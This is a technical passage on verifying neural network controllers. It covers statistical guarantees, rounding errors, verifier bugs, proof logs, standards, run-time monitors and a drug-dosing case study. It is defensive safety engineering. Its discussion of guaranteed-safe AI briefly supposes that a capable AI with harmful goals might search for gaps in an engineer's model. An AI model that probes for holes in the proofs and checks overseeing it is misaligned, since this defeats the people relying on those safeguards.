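Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than the table might suggest, because it limits the share of states where the certificate's conditions fail, not the share of runs that fail. In the ten-variable case, the conditions may fail on up to 0.013% of the state space. A ten-dimensional cube with this share of the volume is 41% as wide as the whole domain in every direction. If such a region lies on the way to the goal, most runs may pass through it. Kong and colleagues state that the bound on the probability of success holds only if the conditions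 are also true in the region that the samples missed.

### Conformal prediction for reachable sets

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction so that the true result falls inside it with a chosen probability. For a closed loop, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Predict the path of each run, for example with a simplified model.
2. Carry out $n$ runs and give each a score, the largest distance between the actual and predicted paths.
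3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the radius, where α is the acceptable probability of a miss.
4. Draw a tube of this radius around the prediction for a new run.

With 99 runs and α = 0.01, the radius is the largest of the 99 scores. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the radius with probability 1/100.

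That 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single set. For these 99 runs, it implies a 37% chance ($0.99^{99}$) that the tube contains fewer than 99% of future runs. Reducing that chance to 10⁻⁶ takes 1,375 runs, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires. Average coverage alone is therefore a much weaker guarantee than coverage stated with β.

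The ranking argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Scores from independent runs of the same closed loop satisfy this. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) checks neural controllers with such runs, drawing a random starting state and random disturbances for each. Scores from successive moments of a single run are not exchangeable, because an error at one moment usually persists into the next. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) warns of this problem when only one time series is available. Scoring each run as a whole avoids the problem, but each run then counts as only one sample.

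Changing the controller after calibration also breaks the assumption. For example, an engineer might add the tube's radius to a robot's safety margin. The robot then takes different paths, other robots react to it, and the old scores no longer represent the new behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for how much the new margins can change a score. Without this adjustment, the engineer has to calibrate again with the new controller.

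### Small in probability, large in space

A sampled tube or box may contain 99% of runs and still miss reachable states far outside it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, published in July 2026 by Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, analyses how many samples it takes to locate the reachable set to within a distance $r$. This level of accuracy requires every reachable state to be within $r$ of the estimate, and every point of the estimate to be within $r$ of a reachable state.

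Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and $e^{LT}$ a limit on how far nearby runs can spread apart during the time horizon $T$. The paper proves that for any method based on independent samples, there is a system on which it fails with probability above β if

$$N < \frac{e^{nLT} R^n}{2^{n+1} r^n} \ln\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

With $R = 10r$, β = 0.05 and nearby runs that can spread by a factor of 2.7, this comes to about 7 million samples for six state variables and 46 trillion for twelve. These are worst cases, and a particular controller may need far fewer.

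Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with a conventional tracking controller. Their fitted trends suggest that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. Choosing starting states that are likely to extend the estimated set reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The theorem does not cover this targeted sampling, but the experiment suggests that targeted sampling also becomes less effective as the number of variables grows.

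This does not affect the zero-failure rule, which does not specify where failures lie. But it matters if an engineer treats a sampled set like one computed by reachability analysis, for instance by routing another vehicle just outside the set's edge.

### When the sampled distribution is not the real one

All these guarantees depend on the distribution from which the scenarios are sampled, and critics can reasonably object that nobody knows the distribution of real traffic. If the scenario generator never produces black ice, a perfect score is no evidence that the controller can handle it.

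If the engineer knows how much more likely each scenario is in reality than in the sample, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the difference, as *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes. The paper's own method reduces the problem by calibrating the error of a plant model instead of the states themselves, so a new controller or new starting states affect the guarantee only if they change that error.

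A limit on how much the sample differs from reality is often easier to justify than an exact figure. If the failure rate under the sampling distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, and no scenario is more than $c$ times as likely in reality as in the sample, the real failure rate is at most $c\varepsilon$. In the Scenic program for the braking lead car, 77.5% of the scenes were emergency stops. If real traffic contains almost none but otherwise matches the program, the remaining scenes are up to 1/0.225 = 4.4 times as common in reality, so 1,375 clean runs support a limit of 4.4% on the real failure rate instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% limit takes 6,134 runs, a moderate increase for a sample that covers emergencies thoroughly.

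If real traffic includes situations that the generator never produces, no finite $c$ exists. The engineer must then add the probability of those situations to the failure rate. If they make up 2% of real driving and the sample represents the rest correctly, a sampled limit of 1% becomes almost 3%. The 2% must come from road data or expert judgement, because more simulations cannot supply it.

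## Where a certificate fails to cover the deployed system

A proof applies to a model of the system, even though it does not depend on a sampling distribution. Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, the plant obeys the stated equations and the sensors err by no more than a stated amount. Any of these assumptions can be false for the real machine, and the verifier may contain a bug.

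### Rounding

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in the 64-bit format, where $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Worked out from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ therefore gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A neuron adds up many products, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from the verifier or change the order between runs. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested guarantees the output of a network as deployed.

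Rounding can also change the shape of a function. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never falls as $x$ rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes falls. It gives 0.9375 at $x = 15$, but 0.9374999 when $x$ is about 0.000003 higher. A proof that relies on SoftSign never falling therefore does not hold for the code.

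These errors are usually small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a neuron that adds 20 products, each no larger than 100, is off by at most about 0.0024, though later layers can amplify the error. The cruise contract limits the command to 0.9 m/s², but the safety argument still holds at 0.919, so it can tolerate an output error of 0.019. A property that holds by only a millionth could be broken by a much smaller error. Engineers can check for this by running the same inputs on the target hardware and in higher precision. If the outputs differ by nearly as much as the margin, the proof is not safe to rely on.

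### Proofs that allow for rounding

A possible remedy is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases, wrong in 3% and gave no verdict in the rest, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

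Another remedy is to keep the usual proof and add a bound on the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for classifiers. The usual proof certifies an input if the winning class leads every other class by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the input and $L$ limits how fast the lead can shrink. Murray requires a lead of more than $L\varepsilon + E$, where $E$ bounds the effect of rounding for every input within $\varepsilon$.

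The share of test images classified correctly and with a certificate fell from 95.4% to 95.2% for a network that reads handwritten digits, and from 36% to 17% for one that classifies small colour photographs. The latter rose to 27.5% after Murray tightened $E$ with measurements from a 64-bit run. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

Murray also searched for test images that the original method falsely certified. At the usual values of $\varepsilon$, the search found none for normally trained networks. It found them only for input changes of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, but someone who can tamper with the weights can make rounding errors much larger. The same idea should apply to controllers, with the engineer subtracting $E$ from the limit on the command. Most verifiers leave this step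 to the user. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic.

### Control envelopes with room for error

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE, which checks a network against a control envelope, to handle bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. In its introductory example, a robot at distance $p$ from a wall chooses a speed $v$ once every $T$ seconds. If the robot can only drive forwards, the envelope permits any $v \ge 0$ with $Tv \le p$.

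In exact arithmetic, this robot never hits the wall. But once it is right at the wall, it must command a speed of exactly zero, and the slightest error can cause a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still carry the robot forward a little in each period, so it has to be able to reverse. With $T = 1$ s and a speed error of up to 0.25 m/s, a robot 0.1 m from the wall is safe if it commands at least 0.15 m/s backwards.

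An envelope is robust if, in every state, it permits some command that stays safe whatever the command error. The cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE work is not robust, because it relies on the car braking at exactly the maximum rate. Verifying the network against a revised envelope with command errors of up to 1.0 took 9.3 minutes, compared with two minutes without errors.

A tool called Daisy then generated fixed-point code, which stores numbers as scaled integers, with a rounding error that provably stays within the bound. A looser bound allows cheaper hardware. For the robot, 32-bit code took 68 machine cycles, while code with at most 17 bits took 30 and still met the bound of 0.25 m/s. However, if the bound has to cover both rounding and actuator errors, code whose rounding error takes up the whole bound leaves no margin for error in the motor.

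Some controllers choose from a short list of commands, such as brake, coast or accelerate. Even a tiny error can change the command chosen for inputs near a decision boundary. The proof therefore has to show that both commands are safe there, as Teuber and colleagues did for a second cruise controller.

Controllers made of lookup tables, like those ReachECO repairs, avoid the problem. Their circuits work on bits, so the hardware computes the same function that the verifier analysed. Rounding remains only where the sensor readings become bits.

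### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Suppose a property requires the command to stay below 0.9. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted an input as a counterexample if its output came within a fixed tolerance of violating the property. But a network whose highest output is 0.89995 satisfies the property and still comes within that tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

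Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The submitted input must lie in the permitted region without any tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. The output then determines the classification, with a tolerance of 0.0001:

| Output in the organisers' run | Classification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90002 | Correct | Full points, and any tool that reported "proved" is wrong |
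| 0.89995 | Correct with tolerance | Full points, but no effect on other tools |
| 0.89900 | Incorrect | Penalty |

The new rule makes the verdicts reproducible but cannot settle every case, because the organisers' run also rounds. If the exact output is 0.89999999, their run might give 0.90000001. Another software version or processor might add the numbers in a different order and put the same input in a different row. A fixed tolerance would only move the boundary where this happens.

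For a real controller, an engineer can usually avoid the question by adjusting the limit. If an output of 0.9000001 would be dangerous, the limit of 0.9 was too high, but if it would be harmless, a slightly higher limit will make the proof clear-cut.

### Bugs in the verifier

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of image-classifying transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

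Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give this case as a reason for building *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with known answers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance while withstanding the usual searches for counterexamples. A verifier that reports "proved" for a property that one of these inputs violates must have a bug. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The team also included ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property in the 2025 competition version was false, which makes that version a weaker test of a tool whose developers knew this.

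A verification tool can also parse the property incorrectly. The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

It takes little compute to run the network on random inputs and check that every neuron stays within the bounds the verifier computed for it. A single value outside the bounds proves there is a bug. The verifier ACT includes a check of this kind but still gave some wrong answers in 2026.

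Verifiers for ordinary software and chips have bugs as well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, and revealed false proofs by commercial tools that chip designers trust when they approve a design. The paper nevertheless expresses doubt that such bugs are very dangerous in practice. That doubt is reasonable when a bug affects only a few unusual inputs and nobody is looking for them. But an engineer who retrains a network until the verifier accepts it may unintentionally select a network that triggers the bug.

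### Proof logs

The surest protection against a verifier's bugs is a proof log, a record that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the log lists the case splits and gives a contradiction for each case. Take the earlier proof that $|x| < 1.5$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs of the two neurons. In the case where the first neuron is on, the log might contain these lines:

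- A violation requires $f_1 + f_2 \ge 1.5$.
- In this case, $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 0$.
- The input box gives $x \le 1$.
- Combining these lines gives $1 \ge 1.5$, which is false.

The checker only has to confirm that the arithmetic is right and that the splits cover every case. It does not need to retrace how the verifier found them. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction.

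*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof logs to Marabou. On ACAS Xu properties, producing the logs increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a log was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

The user then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this is an improvement, because verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct, while a checker can be small enough. Marabou's first checker was written in C++, and its rounding raised doubts about its results. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it. A checked log still does not show that the engineer verified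 the right property or that rounding in the deployed network is harmless.

### When the plant differs from its equations

The cruise benchmark assumes a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.49 m/s² to both cars' acceleration, so after five seconds each is 2.45 m/s faster than it would be on a level road. The gap between them is unchanged, but the required distance grows by 3.4 m because it depends on speed. In the worst case that the contract allows, the margin on a level road was only 0.3 m, so on the slope the gap is 3.1 m too short.

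The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the equations and prove the requirement for every value within the bound. If both cars are on the same slope, which may be anything up to 5%, the maximum acceleration the network may command falls from 0.92 to 0.71 m/s². The form of the disturbance matters as much as its size. If the model gives each car its own slope, then in the worst case the ego car is going downhill and the lead car uphill. The requirement then fails by 0.5 m even if the ego car never accelerates, so an engineer using this model would reject a controller that may be safe.

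Delay can do more harm than an incorrect force. In the loop $x^+ = x + u$, the controller $u = -x$ brings any state to zero in one step. If it receives each measurement one step late, a run that starts at 1 continues 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats. A steady oscillation that appears in the recorded data but not in the simulation is a typical sign of unmodelled delay. Engineers can include the delay in the proof by treating the previous measurement as an additional state variable. Other timing assumptions matter too. For example, the pendulum controller is safe under sample-and-hold but not under continuous feedback.

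An engineer can check whether a bound is realistic by predicting each next state from the model and comparing it with the measured state. Errors that exceed the bound, or that always have the same sign, show that something is missing from the equations. Tests on a new car in good weather may miss the effects of worn brakes and wet roads.

### When the state estimate is wrong

A controller acts on an estimate of the state, which may come from a camera. Lin and colleagues applied their Hamilton-Jacobi method, which allows for bounded errors in the estimate, to a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 s. A simple formula computes the aircraft's steering from a neural network's estimates.

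The error bound came from simulated runway images. The aircraft provably stays on the runway if the bound contains 99.68% of the observed errors, but it can leave the runway in the worst case if the bound is widened to contain 99.7%. Changing the two numbers in the steering formula made the aircraft safe under the wider bound too, so this analysis can also help improve a design.

An error bound that covers 99.68% of estimates can still be exceeded in many runs. If the camera supplies ten estimates a second, a 20-second run uses 200 of them. If the errors were independent, 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the bound. The guarantee would not cover those runs, though most would probably still be safe because the analysis assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. Real errors also tend to cluster, since a shadow that causes an error in one image is usually still there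 in the next.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this worst-case analysis. For a rover that navigates in the dark, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each of many starting states, with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis found, because random errors tend to cancel out instead of repeatedly pushing the rover in the same direction, as the dangerous ones do.

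The consequences of exceeding a bound depend on the system. In the earlier loop $x^+ = 0.5x + w$, raising the disturbance limit from 0.1 to 0.15 weakens the guarantee in proportion, so the state stays within 0.3 of zero instead of 0.2. For the robot at the wall, any error beyond the bound may cause a collision. Engineers can distinguish these cases by repeating the proof with larger bounds until it fails.

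### What no method can settle

Even with a perfect model, reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, because a hybrid system with two variables and a set of switching rules can simulate any computer program. Each variable stores a whole number $n$ as $x = 2^{-n}$. Halving $x$ adds one to $n$, doubling it subtracts one, and the test $x = 1$ detects zero. A method that always decided whether a hybrid system reaches a given state could therefore decide whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

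Undecidability has limited practical importance for controllers. The imitation needs perfect precision, since storing the number 1,000 takes a value of about $10^{-301}$, far smaller than the noise in any real plant. Tools usually run out of time long before undecidability matters. It does mean that every sound tool must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever, but it doesn't affect the validity of the proofs that tools do find. Teuber and colleagues deal with undecidability by checking a decidable condition that is stricter than necessary, so some robust envelopes fail it.

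A proof does not cover hazards left out of the specification and model. A cruise controller can meet a requirement to keep its distance from the car ahead by stopping in the middle of a motorway, where the car behind may hit it. More computation would not reveal this hazard, because the model does not include the car behind. People usually find such omissions through accident reports, road tests, or reviews by people who did not write the specification.

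### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to general AI that acts in the physical world. *Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, and that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. It proposes that AI could find the proofs, however long, and people would only have to trust a small checker.

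*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a framework consisting of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues described a similar scheme for learning systems in 2016. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and may be a limit on the probability of harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes that this can work for the most serious threats. He argues that proofs concern symbols and give only estimates about the world. He considers living bodies and societies far too complex to model well enough, and their initial state impossible to measure precisely. He also doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles before the dangers arrive. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, replied to him and other critics in 2025 that the framework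 promises guarantees relative to a model, which can include uncertainty, rather than certainty about the world. This answers the charge of overclaiming but leaves open whether anyone can build an adequate model of, say, a pandemic.

Dickson's point about symbols applies fully to small controllers, as the sloping road shows. His point about complexity applies much less, because a handful of variables describe a car's motion and engineers can measure the error in the equations. That point applies more to a drug pump, because the system it controls is a patient's body, and to modelling the driver of the car ahead. A few sensors can also measure a controller's initial state within known limits. Existing tools already verify small controllers, so whether AI will help in time hardly matters here.

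Success with controllers is still weak evidence for the larger plan, because a capable AI with harmful goals might search for gaps in an engineer's model, while wind exposes them only by chance.

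## Assembling the safety case, with protection at run time

No single proof covers a deployed controller completely, so an assessor, perhaps from a regulator, a hospital or the manufacturer, has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. The engineer's safety case should make this judgement possible by dividing the claim that the controller is safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

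### Joining claims, assumptions and evidence

For the cruise controller, the main claim might be that the car keeps its safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. The argument could run as follows:

1. The network never commands more than 0.9 m/s² for inputs in the stated box. An open-loop proof supports this.
2. If so, and if the lead car's command never falls below −2 m/s², the margin stays positive. The contract's calculation supports this.
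3. The real cars follow the equations to within a stated error, for which the calculation leaves room. Measurements on a test track support this.
4. Lead drivers rarely brake harder than assumed. Traffic recordings support this.
5. When one does, an emergency brake prevents a crash. This needs a separate proof or separate tests.

The first two claims are theorems, but the fourth is an estimate, which limits what the whole argument can show. The theorems do not apply when a lead driver brakes harder than assumed, so safety in those episodes depends entirely on the fifth claim.

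Each kind of evidence supports a particular kind of claim:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can fail | A counterexample that others can reproduce | How often it fails |
| The command stays within a limit | Open-loop proof | What the plant does |
| The loop is safe for a fixed time | Reachability proof | Everything after that time |
| The loop is safe without a time limit | Invariant set, barrier certificate or control envelope | Starting states outside the set |
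| At most a share ε of runs fail | Random runs of the final controller | Other distributions, and where the failures lie |
| The model matches the plant | Measurements on the real machine | Conditions nobody measured |
| The code computes what the verifier analysed | Rounding bound, tests on the target hardware | Hardware faults |
| Situations outside the proof end safely | Verified monitor and fallback controller | Faults that affect both |
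| The requirement is the right one | Hazard analysis, accident reports, independent review | Hazards nobody thought of |

The table leaves out guided searches that found no failure, because they prove none of these claims. They are still worth reporting, with the number of runs and the ranges searched, because an assessor should be suspicious of a design that nobody tried hard to break.

### Failure-rate targets

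Regulators often express "safe enough" as a maximum failure rate. For large aeroplanes, catastrophic failures may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, hazardous failures once in ten million and major failures once in 100,000. Components that could cause these failures receive development assurance levels A, B and C respectively, and level D covers minor failures. For software, the level determines how rigorously the developer must work and is not a measured failure rate.

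Tests alone can rarely show that a network meets such a target. If a scenario arises ten times an hour, even the target for major failures allows only one failure per million occurrences. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 million test runs without a failure. A safety case therefore usually needs a proof, or separate protection that limits the harm when the network fails.

### What the standards ask

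By October 2026, several relevant documents had appeared, but the main aviation standard for machine learning was still a draft.

| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Aviation | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Aviation | Draft guidance, comments closed August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed specifications, not in force |
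| EUROCAE ED-324 / SAE ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Published in parts |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published technical report, no binding requirements |
| IEC 61511 | Process industry | In force, does not consider neural networks |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight (EASA, 2026). At Level 3, a person can intervene only to a limited extent or not at all. A network that steers by itself many times a second may therefore belong to Level 3, which only the proposed Issue 3 explores. That draft also adds reinforcement learning, according to EASA's announcement of the consultation.

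The proposed specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

ED-324 is a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. In August 2025, their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December 2026, and it lists a report on what reinforcement learning would require beyond the standard for June 2027. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first edition will cover only levels C and D. They also report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by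 supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. So even with strong proofs, a neural network flight controller whose failure could be catastrophic has no agreed route to approval.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the finished network. A proof about the finished network could help, for example by bounding how much its output changes when its inputs change slightly. Test coverage, a standard measure for ordinary avionics software, is not very informative for a network, because a single test can exercise every neuron.

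Formal methods are generally optional in aviation. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that they can support several objectives in Issue 2, including robustness and intended behaviour. Its industrial example was estimating the remaining life of bearings for ground maintenance, so the project did not test a proof about a closed-loop system.

Under EASA's approach, a tool such as a verifier may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is reliable, if other checks fully and independently confirm its output. Otherwise, the required level of qualification depends on the risk. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to produce proof logs, which an independent checker could use to confirm the verifier's result.

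Outside aviation, formal methods have firmer support. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The paper also attributes to these documents a workflow in which a safety engineer derives the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal methods expert translates it into a property that a tool can check. The three often have to repeat these steps because their fields use different terms.

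The relevant standard for CERN's large industrial facilities, such as cooling plants, is IEC 61511. It governs safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when, for example, a temperature gets too high. Fink and colleagues point out that the standard does not address the use of neural networks in this role. An engineer might therefore use a network to hold a temperature near 30 °C and leave the shutdown at 60 °C to conventional equipment.

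### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

Run-time assurance applies the same division of work to a single controller. The network stays in control only while a simpler, verified fallback controller could still keep the system safe. A monitor watches the state, and a switching rule decides which controller acts. The Simplex architecture introduced this arrangement in the 1990s, and SOTER builds it into a programming framework for robots. Shielding instead checks each command and replaces unsafe ones. A control envelope can serve as a shield.

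Let $R$ be an invariant set of the loop with the fallback in control, and let it contain no unsafe state. Let $\Delta$ be the time between the monitor's decisions. The system is safe, although nobody has verified the network, if two conditions hold:

- The system starts in $R$.
- The monitor leaves the network in control for the next $\Delta$ only if the state would remain in $R$ throughout, whatever commands the network gave within the actuators' limits.

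At each decision, either the network stays in control and cannot take the state out of $R$ before the next decision, or the fallback takes over and keeps the state in $R$. This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining. But it needs a proof for the fallback, correct monitoring and switching software, and sufficiently accurate state measurements.

Suppose the lead car drives at constant speed, the ego car is closing in at 20 m/s, and the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² until the closing speed is zero. Braking then takes $20^2/16 = 25$ m. If the network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the monitor decides every 0.1 s, the gap can shrink by 2.0 m before the next decision, and the car then needs 25.5 m to brake. The monitor must switch to the fallback when the gap falls below 27.5 m. With decisions every 0.5 s, this limit rises to 37.8 m. SOTER checks two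 periods ahead to leave time for the fallback to take over, which raises the limit from 27.5 to 30.1 m with decisions every 0.1 s.

An early switch reduces performance because the fallback takes over in situations the network might have handled well. A shield can interfere less because it has to check only the command the network outputs.

### How run-time protection fails

If the engineer sets the limit at the braking distance of 25 m and forgets the time between decisions, the monitor switches too late. At a gap of 25.1 m, it would leave the network in control. If the network then accelerated, the next decision would come at 23.1 m, and the cars would collide at about 6 m/s despite full braking. Slow brakes or delayed measurements have the same effect, so the calculation has to include them.

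If the monitor and the network use the same sensor, a fault in it can make both fail. If the sensor overstates the gap by 10 m, a monitor with a limit of 27.5 m switches at a true gap of 17.5 m, and the cars collide at 11 m/s. Such shared faults can account for most failures. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the protection independently fails in one of 10,000 such cases. Together these failures cause an accident once in 10 million hours. If a sensor fault that makes both fail occurs once in 100,000 hours, accidents become about 100 times as frequent. The monitor needs an independent sensor, or a limit that allows for the largest possible sensor error.

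If the monitor returns control to the network too soon, the car switches constantly between the network and the fallback. The fallback brakes until the gap is just above the limit, then the network accelerates until the fallback takes over again. This can keep a safe gap ahead, but it wears out the brakes and may surprise the driver behind. The usual remedy is to return control only when the car is well inside $R$, for example by switching to the fallback at 30 m and back to the network at 40 m.

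Switching can also make a system unstable if the switching rule does not check $R$, for instance because it switches whenever the network's output seems uncertain. Suppose one loop has next state $(0.5x_1 + 5x_2,\ 0.5x_2)$ and another has next state $(0.5x_1,\ 5x_1 + 0.5x_2)$. Each converges to zero on its own, but alternating between them takes the state from $(0, 1)$ to $(5, 0.5)$ and then to $(2.5, 25.25)$, and it keeps growing. Proving that each loop is stable therefore does not prove that the system is stable when it switches between them.

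### Vancomycert, from claim to proof

*Vancomycert*, published in June 2026, shows how the pieces of a formal argument fit together for a system that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The paper cites a clinical study in which 31.7% of patients developed kidney damage from the drug.

The controller is a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours, it chooses a dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It learned to imitate a rule-based controller from simulations of 50 patients, each lasting 24 days.

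The claim is that the concentration never exceeds a limit $C_{safe}$, however many doses the patient receives. The plant model treats the body as a single volume $V_d$. After a dose $D$, the concentration is

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as $KD$, where $K$ depends only on the patient. The argument then has three steps:

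1. **Reduce the claim to one dose.** If the current concentration is $c$ and the network gives the dose $f(c)$, it is enough that $c + K f(c) \le C_{safe}$. This condition is linear in the network's input and output, so an open-loop verifier can check it.
2. **Check the network.** The engineer writes the condition in Vehicle, a language for properties of networks, which translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou.
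3. **Extend the result to all later doses.** Vehicle also exports the condition to Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written largely by people. The proof uses induction on the number of doses. By the time of the next dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the old drug can only decline while the new dose adds at most $K f(c)$.

With invented values of $k_a = 1$ and $k_e = 0.1$ per hour, $V_d = 50$ litres and a limit of 20 mg/L, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and $K$ is 0.0155 mg/L per milligram. If the blood already contains 6 mg/L, the network may give at most 904 mg. The true peak would be about 18.7 mg/L rather than 20, because the body eliminates some of the old drug while it absorbs the new dose.

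The paper reports that the trained network meets the condition and that Rocq accepted the general theorem. It gives no run times, and nobody evaluated how well the network treats patients. A network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the claim, so the proof does not show that the controller is useful.

An assessor would have to examine several remaining assumptions:

- **The patient's constants do not change.** If failing kidneys halve $k_e$ in the example and the controller still uses the old value, a dose of 904 mg raises the concentration to 20.6 mg/L. Vancomycin itself can cause this damage. The Rocq proof covers many patients, but the engineer has to rerun the network check for each new set of constants.
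- **The patient swallows the drug.** Hospitals normally give vancomycin for infections of the blood or organs through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model would need a different equation for that.
- **No drug is left from earlier treatment.** The theorem's total adds up only the controller's own doses. Drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the total afterwards. A controller that measures the whole concentration would probably still be safe, but the theorem as stated does not show it.
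- **The pump treats tiny doses as zero.** Marabou could not handle the original inequality exactly, so the engineers split it. Within 1% of the limit, the network must output less than a small number, which the proof counts as zero. The real pump has to do the same.
- **The tools are correct.** Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a proof log to check. An error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation would invalidate the conclusion.

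The paper's text also reverses the signs for the two cases $k_e < k_a$ and $k_a < k_e$, which determine how to round the exponentials. The specification in its appendix gives them correctly. An assessor should therefore read the formula the tool checked as well as the description of it.

The condition is also simple enough to enforce at run time. A shield could cap every dose at $(C_{safe} - c)/K$, and the same induction would then apply to any network, verified or not. Verifying the network also shows that the cap will never change a dose within the checked range. Neither approach helps if the blood test underestimates the concentration, since the network, the cap and the proof all rely on that reading.

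### Questions for the assessor

- Could a controller that does nothing meet the requirement? A network that withholds vancomycin would pass the safety check.
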